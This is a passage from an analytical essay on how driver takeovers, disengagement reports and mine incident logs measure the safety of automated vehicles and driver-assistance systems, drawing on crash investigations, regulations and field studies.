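Many takeovers had nothing to do with a failure, because the driver was turning off the road, changing lanes or stopping at a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. This sorting required some judgement. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

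In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the assistance disengaged. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, so it matters mainly for interpreting the data. Drivers often turn the assistance off by pressing the brake, so a log that records only the disengagement can make them seem slightly slower than they were.

Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

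This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. If s is the gap and c the closing speed, the time to collision is s/c. It starts to rise only when the driver brakes hard enough to reduce the closing speed at a rate above

c² / s

With a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, that rate is 3.3 m/s². But half of it, about 1.7 m/s², is enough to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, so a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will avoid the crash even though the time to collision falls at first. Wang and Zhou also caution that their data can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

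Most of these takeovers were not close calls. When the car was approaching a vehicle ahead, the median of the shortest time to collision fell from 12.8 to 8.7 seconds. The researchers separately analyzed 749 takeovers they had selected as safety-critical. In 43% of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those rapid approaches, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the driver took over. In about 30%, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The car may not have detected it properly, but it isn't possible to tell from the recordings which part failed.

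To study what prompts drivers to step in, Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to 822 takeovers, then compared how the assisted car approached the vehicle ahead with how the model predicted a person would have. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. With a 40 m gap, an extra 0.4 m/s of closing speed raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. The comparison helps explain takeovers but adds little to predicting them. Including it raised the accuracy of the researchers' predictions from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

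Even a clip that looks critical may show a routine takeover. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), which reuses the collection to test warning software, starts with 285 potentially critical clips. Two of its authors reviewed them all and kept 221 in which the driver had taken over mainly for safety. They discarded the rest, including takeovers for comfort, for roadworks and at known limits of the system. Leaving these out makes sense for testing hazard warnings, but takeovers at roadworks and system limits most resemble a Level 3 handover.

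### Two crashes in which nobody took over

The drivers missing from ADAS-TO appear in crash investigations. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Level 2 system from Ford that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways but requires them to keep watching the road.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered.

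Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow the car for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this limit because at high speed the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. The limit was meant to prevent unnecessary braking, like that caused by a haul truck's false safety trip, but it left the driver to deal with real obstacles. The owner's manual did not mention it. A separate emergency braking system could respond to stationary vehicles at those speeds, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the system's detection confidence to be high enough to trigger braking in conditions like these.

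The car had a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. After five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver would get a visual warning, usually with a chime. More urgent sounds and a vibration would follow, and finally the car would brake to 10 km/h or a stop. This escalation is similar to a Level 3 takeover request, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look at a screen 96% of the time without triggering a warning.

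In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the car travelled 167 m. The driver looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, or about 13 m of travel. For most of the remaining time he was looking at the central screen, which showed the navigation. The monitoring system still classed him as attentive and gave no alert.

The second crash happened eight days later on a motorway in Philadelphia. A Ford using BlueCruise drove at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit and hit two stationary cars, killing their drivers. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by her phone. The camera could not distinguish drivers looking at the road from drivers looking at a phone held in front of them. BlueCruise also allowed hands-free driving in roadworks if the lanes were open and wide enough.

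Just before each crash, the driver of the car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles, though the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. An attentive driver therefore had some chance of avoiding the stopped vehicles.

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers but also criticised Ford's design. It recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone. The crashes show that a driver can fail without missing a takeover request, because a Level 2 system depends on the driver to detect hazards that the system has not. Two crashes are too few to show how often BlueCruise drivers fail to respond.

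### Whether a timed handover can be safe

Critics argue that carmakers should not build systems that need a timed handover. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* explains that the car has to detect a problem, alert the driver and then keep driving safely for several seconds in conditions it may not fully interpret. An expert it quotes concludes that the "juice isn't worth the squeeze". On this view, a carmaker should either keep the driver watching, as at Level 2, or remove the need for a driver within the ODD, as at Level 4.

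The BlueCruise crashes are strong evidence against FleetPoint's claim that the Level 2 approach avoids the problem because the driver stays engaged. The driver is supposed to stay engaged, but the more reliably a system steers and brakes, the less reason the driver has to watch it. A Level 2 driver may also have to notice a hazard without any warning, whereas a Level 3 driver should get a request to take over.

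In defence of Level 3, the UN regulation requires the car to keep driving during the request, avoid collisions and stop if nobody takes over. A slow driver should then cause an inconvenient stop rather than a crash. Mercedes and BMW both say they may return to Level 3, which suggests that neither considers the handover problem unsolvable.

This defence is convincing for a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a book, as long as the car can stop somewhere reasonably safe. It is weaker for a driver who grabs the wheel immediately without understanding the traffic, because the car doesn't need to stop once someone has taken over. Giving drivers more time won't help much if they take control before using it.

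A carmaker could reduce this risk by requiring the driver to watch the road for a few seconds before the system hands back control. The Philadelphia crash shows that a camera can be fooled, but even an imperfect check would catch a driver still looking down. The driver would also need a way to override the check in an emergency. Wang and Zhou suggest that cars may also need to support the driver's braking after the handover, since the gap to the vehicle ahead often keeps shrinking while the driver responds.

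A carmaker could also avoid handing over a moving car by having the system drive to a service area or another safe stopping place, where the driver would take over. Drivers would have as much time as they needed, but the system would have to cope with every unplanned event on the way, including roadworks and heavy rain. It would then be close to a Level 4 system, which Mercedes does not expect to put into series-production private cars until after 2030.

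The case for a timed handover is strongest in slow motorway traffic, where a stop is less dangerous and the car travels a shorter distance while the driver prepares. The case is much less certain at 130 km/h. Neither Mercedes nor BMW has sold a Level 3 system that works above 95 km/h, so their customers' experience can't show whether timed handovers work at that speed.

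## What stop and intervention logs can show

Mines, robotaxi companies and carmakers log when a vehicle stops or a person steps in. These logs can show how often this happens and how long it lasts. Comparing two logs also requires knowing who was supervising, where the vehicles drove and what each company chose to record.

"Disengagement" and "intervention" mean different things in the logs. A disengagement is a logged switch from automated to manual control, while an intervention is any human action needed to keep the vehicle safe or moving. A driver who switches the system off to leave the motorway causes a disengagement but not an intervention. A remote assistant who tells a robotaxi which lane is open intervenes, but the car stays in automated mode, so the intervention is not included in a count of disengagements.

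### Distance and time between interventions

Engineers often summarise a log with two averages:

mean distance between interventions = distance driven in automated mode / number of interventions

mean time between interventions = time spent in automated mode / number of interventions

Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, calculated both for a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on the campus of UC San Diego in the summer and autumn of 2019. It covered 89.9 km in 6.9 hours of automated driving. They report an intervention every 380 m, which implies about 236 in total:

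89,900 m / 236 ≈ 381 m

24,840 s / 236 ≈ 105 s

The published averages are 380 m and 106 seconds, and rounding explains the difference. The vehicle made 53 round trips of 1.6 or 1.9 km, so the safety driver took over four or five times a trip. Each takeover lasted 12 seconds and 23 m on average, so the driver was in control for about a tenth of the time.

These figures describe a university prototype from 2019 and provide little evidence about current robotaxis, but they show how the two averages can disagree. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a full-size electric van on quiet public roads, limited to 5.4 km/h. The safety driver took over seven times in 1,106 m and 13.5 minutes. That is once every 158 m, less than half the mail vehicle's distance, but once every 116 seconds, slightly longer than the mail vehicle's interval. The van looks worse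 by distance mainly because it was slower.

A small count also makes either average unreliable. If interventions are independent of each other, the relative uncertainty in a count of n is roughly 1/√n, which is about 7% for the mail vehicle's 236 interventions and 38% for the van's seven.

Both formulas divide by zero when there are no interventions. A common rule of thumb is that if a vehicle has driven a distance D without an intervention, we can say with 95% confidence only that its mean distance between interventions is above D/3. After 300 km without an intervention, the true mean could still be about 100 km.

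### What a useful record holds

The log needs details of each event to show why people stepped in, which an average can't do. The table uses an invented example of a haul truck that has stopped in dust.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Obstacle detection reported an object 15 m ahead in the lane |
| Mode | Automated before the stop, exception mode after it |
| ODD state | Dry road, thick dust, network working |
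| Who acted | A grader driver checked the road and a controller cleared the truck |
| What the system proposed | Stay stopped until someone clears the object |
| Outcome | Nobody found an object, and there was no contact |
| Time to resume | 9 minutes, of which 7 were spent waiting for the grader driver |

An analyst can identify a probable false safety trip from the trigger and the outcome together, but cannot be certain, because an animal might have caused the stop and walked off before the grader driver arrived. The ODD state helps distinguish a truck that braked too readily in conditions it should handle from one that was right to stop.

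Recording the system's proposal separately from the person's action is especially important. In the Austin school bus incident, investigators could trace the wrong decision to the remote assistant because they had both the car's question and the assistant's answer. If the log had contained only "passed stopped bus", the software would have seemed the likely cause.

The time it takes to resume automated operation shows which problems cause the most delay. On the automated forklift in Austria, one positioning failure accounted for most of the time in manual control, though a simple count of interventions gave it the same weight as a button press.

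The company also has to log the hours and kilometres without stops or interventions, divided by mode and type of road, so that people can calculate how often stops and interventions occur.

Some of this is better recorded by a machine, and the rest by a person. On the mail vehicle, a logging device stored the vehicle's position, its speed and the automated system's on/off signal, all with exact times. A second team member on board wrote down the type of intervention, the driver and the weather.

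### 998 incidents at one mine

Mines kept incident databases long before they had automated trucks, so their records allow a comparison with human drivers. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, reviewed 1,223 incident reports from one mine in Western Australia. The reports cover the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine changed from manual to driverless trucks. The database had few useful categories, so the researchers read the descriptions, sorted the incidents themselves, and found 998 that involved a haul truck.

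| | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours driven | 968 | 866 |
| Most common type | Driver injury (136) | Lane breach (190) |
| Second most common type | Truck struck by another machine, such as an excavator (135) | Possible collision detected (135) |
| Leading hazard | Driver unaware of the situation (140) | Wet or slippery road (116) |
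| Second hazard | Being loaded or struck by an excavator (107) | Clean-up machines in the loading area (66) |

The driverless rate is about a tenth lower, but the manual rate includes injuries to drivers, who hurt their backs, necks and shoulders on rough roads and under heavy loading. Driverless trucks have nobody in the cab to be hurt this way. The driverless operation had three injuries, all to people working on or around the trucks. When injuries are excluded from both rates, the driverless rate is higher, at about 860 incidents per million hours compared with 735 for manual trucks.

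Other exclusions favour the driverless trucks. Manual trucks have no virtual lanes, so they cannot log lane breaches. The control system also detects possible collisions with other machines, whereas a near miss between two manned vehicles may be recorded only if a driver reports it. Lane breaches and possible collisions make up three-quarters of the driverless incidents. Without them, the driverless rate falls to about 215.

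Comparing hazards is more informative than comparing rates. In the driverless trucks, lapses of attention in the cab disappeared and wet roads became the leading hazard. Manual trucks also slid, in 20 of the incidents, but Pascoe and colleagues note that the drivers of those trucks could warn each other about the road.

A database search limited to health and safety missed many of the driverless incidents, because staff had filed them as "financial". This is understandable if a truck with nobody in it damages only itself, but a mine that counted only its safety entries would have concluded that driverless trucks were much safer than they were.

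The incident database cannot give a rate of false safety trips, because staff evidently did not report most stops as incidents. It lists only 14 driverless incidents in which a truck stopped suddenly for an object, in roughly 500,000 hours of driving. Even at one such stop per 1,000 hours, there would have been about 500.

The researchers acknowledge that someone else might have sorted the incidents differently, that staff may not have reported every incident, and that the study covers a single mine.

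### Where the fall of more than 90% comes from

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a fall of more than 90% in Jimblebar's incident rate. That figure comes from a chart in this study that combines manual and driverless incidents.

| Financial year | Incidents per million hours |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 589.1 |
| 2015 | 857.9 |
| 2016 | 723.6 |
| 2017 | 540.0 |
| 2018 | 51.0 |

The rate fell from 589.1 to 51.0, a drop of about 91%, so Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote the study correctly. But it fell by only 8% between 2014 and 2017, and almost all of the drop came in the final year.

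If the two rates in the study are right, replacing manual trucks with driverless ones can't explain a drop that large. Moving every hour of driving from a rate of 968 to one of 866 would reduce incidents by 11%. Pascoe and colleagues attribute the fall to more truck hours and fewer incidents, as automation removed hazards such as jolts to the driver. The driverless trucks may also have improved greatly by 2018, or staff may have begun to report less. Driverless rates for each year would help to decide between these explanations, but the study does not give them.

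A more basic problem is that the study's average for the whole period, 921.4 incidents per million hours, is higher than the rate in any single year. An average cannot exceed the highest value it combines, so the yearly rates must be based on different hours or incidents from the overall rate, or one set contains a mistake. The yearly rates are more doubtful, because the overall rate fits both the total of 998 incidents and the statement that the trucks drove "over a million" hours.

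The fall may still be real. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues mention company presentations in which BHP later reported that safety at the mine continued to improve, and Rio Tinto, another mining company, reported about ten times fewer collision near misses at automated sites. The 91% figure is weak evidence for the size of the improvement, and it isn't a fall in collisions, since the 998 incidents include sore backs and a load of ore tipped on the wrong pile.

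### The regulator's 53 summaries

The 53 summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed cover only incidents that the Western Australian regulator selected as lessons for other mines.

| What happened | Summaries |
|---|---|
| A manned vehicle entered the truck's permission line and the truck braked | 18, including 7 collisions |
| The truck lost traction on a wet road | 10 |
| Cases the review describes one by one, such as a lightning strike, an accidental switch to manual and two faulty recoveries | 5 |
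| Not sorted by type | About 20 |

The list is good evidence that each of these failures can happen. It also shows that encroachments by manned vehicles are a recurring problem. The same problem occurred at Pascoe and colleagues' mine, where possible collisions made up 31% of driverless incidents.

But the summaries cannot be used to calculate rates, because they do not include the number of hours the trucks drove. The fleet was also growing fast, with 706 automated haul trucks in Australia by 2022, so five summaries in a later year could reflect a much lower risk than two in an earlier one.

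The regulator's summaries also cover only a small share of incidents. Pascoe and colleagues counted 432 driverless incidents at one mine in five years, eight times the number of summaries the regulator published for the whole state in more than eleven years. Serious incidents are presumably more likely to reach the regulator and appear in a summary. In the summaries, 7 of 18 encroachments (39%) ended in a collision, but that isn't a reliable estimate for all encroachments, whose collision rate is probably far lower.

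### California's disengagement reports

The best-known intervention figures from public roads come from California. For years, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements annually, and commentators used the results to rank the companies.

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report a disengagement with a driver on board if the technology had failed or if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take over immediately. The second condition depends on judgement. Suppose a test car passes close to a cyclist and the driver steers away. One company reviews the recording, decides that the car would have left enough room and does not report the takeover. Another reports every takeover in which its driver was worried. Both can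 claim to have followed the rule, but the second company looks worse because it reports more disengagements.

Paz and colleagues complained in 2020 that most of the reports did not relate the number of disengagements to distance and time, so five disengagements could have happened in 10 miles or in 10,000. Even with mileage, the companies would not have been comparable, because a mile on an empty motorway is much easier to drive than one in the centre of San Francisco.

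The DMV has now abandoned the measure. On 28 April 2026 it announced that it had adopted new rules, summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect immediately and others were to follow over the next few months. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one, but the rule's wording is narrower. Given this inconsistency, the companies are very unlikely to have all counted disengagements the same way.

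The new rules require companies to report:

- system failures, meaning cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving
- immobilisations, which apply only to vehicles running without a driver
- hard braking
- collisions, in more detail than before
- the number of miles driven

Reports of immobilisations are the most useful addition, since a driverless car that gets stuck has no test driver to disengage it. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, welcomed a change to the draft that seemed intended to record how stuck vehicles affect emergency crews, railways and other street users. With such reports, officials would not need to rely on companies to volunteer at a hearing how long their cars blocked the road.

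It is less clear whether shorter stops count. The DMV amended the definition to explain that "manual intervention" includes actions such as a person driving the stopped car away. A car that holds up traffic for ten minutes while waiting for a remote assistant, and then continues, may therefore not count as immobilised.

The system-failure category has a bigger gap. Commenters on the draft asked for this measure so that companies would not have to report routine deactivations. But an automated driving system can make a dangerous decision when every part is working. If a test driver takes over because the car has misread a line of cones, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The haul truck that slid down an overwatered ramp "operated as designed" in much the same way. SAE International also distinguishes a system failure from an exit from the ODD, so a takeover in unexpectedly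 heavy rain might not be reportable either. How much readers can learn from the new figures will depend on how strictly the DMV interprets "degradation".

Hard braking is the closest measure in the new rules to a count of false safety trips. But the total includes braking for a child as well as braking for a plastic bag, so a lower total could mean that the cars had become better at recognising bags or worse at detecting children.

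The federal crash-reporting order does not fill these gaps, because it does not cover stops without a crash. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated vehicles, and Cruise's incomplete reports fell under this requirement. But a robotaxi can block a fire engine for 20 minutes, or stall at a dark traffic light with a hundred others, without appearing in the federal crash data.

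### Sorting takeovers by cause

After listing takeovers, engineers need to decide what to repair. Huang and colleagues tried a careful method for this on the seven takeovers in their slow-moving van.

An AI model in the van used camera images to plan a path for the next few seconds, and a separate controller turned the path into steering and speed. A new plan arrived about every 1.5 seconds. The team compared two controllers. "Plan tracking" recalculated the steering a hundred times a second from the latest plan and the van's current position. "Command hold" calculated the steering and speed once per plan and kept them until the next plan arrived, so the van can drift off its path when they no longer suit its position.

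Afterwards, a blinded rater classified each takeover without knowing which controller had been running, which run it came from or when it happened. A rater who knew that command hold was in use would have expected outdated commands and might have found more of them.

| Cause | Plan tracking | Command hold |
|---|---|---|
| Plan error | 2 | 2 |
| Stale command | 0 | 1 |
| External | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |

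A better model might prevent a plan error, and a different controller or a faster computer might prevent a stale command, but none of these changes will prevent a takeover with an external cause. In this test, more than half of the takeovers came from the plan itself, so changing only the controller would not have helped much.

Measuring delay is not enough to classify a takeover. At the driver's first takeover, the image behind the current plan was 2.6 seconds old, the oldest of all seven, but the rater attributed that takeover to an external cause. The one takeover attributed to a stale command involved an image 2.5 seconds old. An automatic rule that attributed every takeover with an old image to a stale command would have misclassified the first one.

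The difference between one stale command and none is far too small to show that plan tracking is better, although Huang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in simulation. Both plan-tracking runs also came first, so the road or the driver's patience may have changed before the later runs. There was only one rater, so it is impossible to measure how often a second would have disagreed. In the ADAS-TO collection of driver-assistance takeovers, new labels matched the original ones only about four times in five.

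### Cautious drivers raise the count

Blinding the rater does not correct for the driver's habits if those habits determine which takeovers happen. Suppose a test car meets 100 awkward situations in 1,000 km, two of which would end in a crash if nobody acted. A cautious driver takes over in 50 of the 100 situations, including both dangerous ones. A relaxed driver takes over in five and misses one of the dangerous ones.

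Mean distance between interventions depends on the driver as well as the car. If two people test identical cars, a cautious driver might intervene every 20 km and never crash, while a relaxed driver might intervene every 200 km and crash once. The relaxed driver's car would score ten times better on this measure.

A company that rewards low intervention counts encourages its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics research, that fewer interventions may save money but that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe. In the extreme case, a driver who never looks up from a phone records no interventions, even when one is needed to prevent a crash.

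Time to resume has a similar weakness in mines, because the controller with the shortest times may be clearing trucks without waiting for anyone to check the road.

The mail vehicle had the same safety driver throughout, which makes its summer and autumn figures easier to compare, but it is unclear how much of the 380 m is due to the vehicle and how much to the driver. In a later set of trips, Huang and colleagues showed only a label for each model on the screen, so the safety driver did not know which configuration was driving. A driver who knows the system has been deliberately weakened will probably take over sooner. A company with several drivers could also rotate them at random between software versions, so that no version gets all the cautious ones.

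### Easy routes lower it

The mail vehicle's mean distance between interventions fell from 414 m in summer to 283 m in autumn. Paz and colleagues attribute the drop to the start of term, when students filled the paths. Without that information, a reader might have attributed it to a faulty software update.

Differences in routes can even make the better system look worse. In this invented example, two companies each drive a million kilometres, and company B's system is twice as good as company A's on both types of road.

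| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 900,000 km | 100,000 km |
| Motorway interventions | 90 (one per 10,000 km) | 5 (one per 20,000 km) |
| City driving | 100,000 km | 900,000 km |
| City interventions | 200 (one per 500 km) | 900 (one per 1,000 km) |
| Overall | One per 3,448 km | One per 1,105 km |

Company A appears three times better because it mostly drives on motorways. Comparing performance on the same type of road avoids this problem, so Paz and colleagues divide each trip by road type. Alleys and footpaths without marked lanes made up 22% of the length of one of their two delivery routes and 58% of the other.

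They also mapped the driver's interventions by dividing the campus into small squares and counting the interventions in each. Such a map can quickly reveal a troublesome junction. But they scaled the counts by the highest count in any square, not by how often the vehicle passed through. As a result, a square near the mailing centre, which every trip crosses, can look worse than a difficult one that the vehicle seldom visits. Dividing each count by the number of passes would correct this.

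Interventions per kilometre may also fall when a company narrows its ODD, for example by taking its cars off motorways or parking them during storms, even if the software has not changed. The restriction can improve safety, but the lower rate does not show how the cars would cope if the company lifted it.

### What a replay can recover

Logs also cannot show what the system would have done if the driver had not taken over. If the driver braked, for example, the system might have braked too. Companies try to find out by replaying the event in simulation.

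Suppose a driver takes over and brakes at 36 km/h, 20 m from a stalled vehicle. The replay indicates that the system would have begun to brake 0.8 seconds later, after the car had travelled another 8 m. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 m, so the car would have stopped 2 m short, and the takeover appears unnecessary. If the road was wet and allowed only 4 m/s², braking would have taken 12.5 m, and the car would have hit the vehicle at about 7 km/h. Whether the takeover was necessary therefore depends on the road's grip, which the log may not include.

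The simplest kind of replay feeds the recorded sensor data to the software and compares the software's plan with what the driver did. Engineers call this an open-loop test because the plan does not affect what the software receives next. The test can show what the system had detected and planned at the moment of the takeover, if the car stored the data and the engineers run the same software version the car was using.

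After the driver takes over, the log soon becomes a misleading guide to what the system would have done. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s² and the system would have kept its speed, the real car is 1.5 m behind the hypothetical one after one second and 13.5 m behind after three. The recorded images then show the road from a different place than the car would have reached under the system's control.

In a closed-loop simulation, the car follows its own plans and the simulator generates new sensor data to match, which can show how small errors build up. Huang and colleagues tested this effect on real roads by blacking out the two side cameras of a model that needs three views. While a person drove, the model's plans in the turn were typically 0.77 m from the path actually driven, almost the same as the 0.73 m with all the cameras. But when the model drove, the van drifted out of its lane in both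 trips, after less than 50 m.

In a second case, error on recordings was just as misleading about which model drove better. The team trained a model further on local recordings, which reduced its average error on a recorded trip from 1.12 m to less than 0.9 m. The original model had completed all five of its test trips, but the retrained one drifted to the right in both of its trips, and the driver had to take over.

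Engineers running a closed-loop simulation still have to assume how other people would behave. If a cyclist stopped because the test driver braked, the recording cannot show what the cyclist would have done if the car had kept going. Engineers can simulate several reactions, from stopping at once to riding on, and report how many end in a collision, but the resulting range depends on the reactions they chose. A replay also cannot show anything the sensors missed, such as a child hidden behind a bus.

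Timing is another source of error in replays. Huang and colleagues timed the same models on a laboratory computer and on the van's computer, which had the same type of graphics processor. One model took 0.78 seconds to produce a plan in the laboratory and 1.21 seconds in the van with its other systems running. A replay in the laboratory could therefore show the software reacting in time when it had not done so on the road. Replays should include the delays recorded in the vehicle.

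A company has an interest in concluding that a takeover was unnecessary and removing it from the count. It can still use simulation honestly if it publishes both the total number of takeovers and the number the simulation classed as dangerous, and states what it assumed about grip, delays and other people's reactions.
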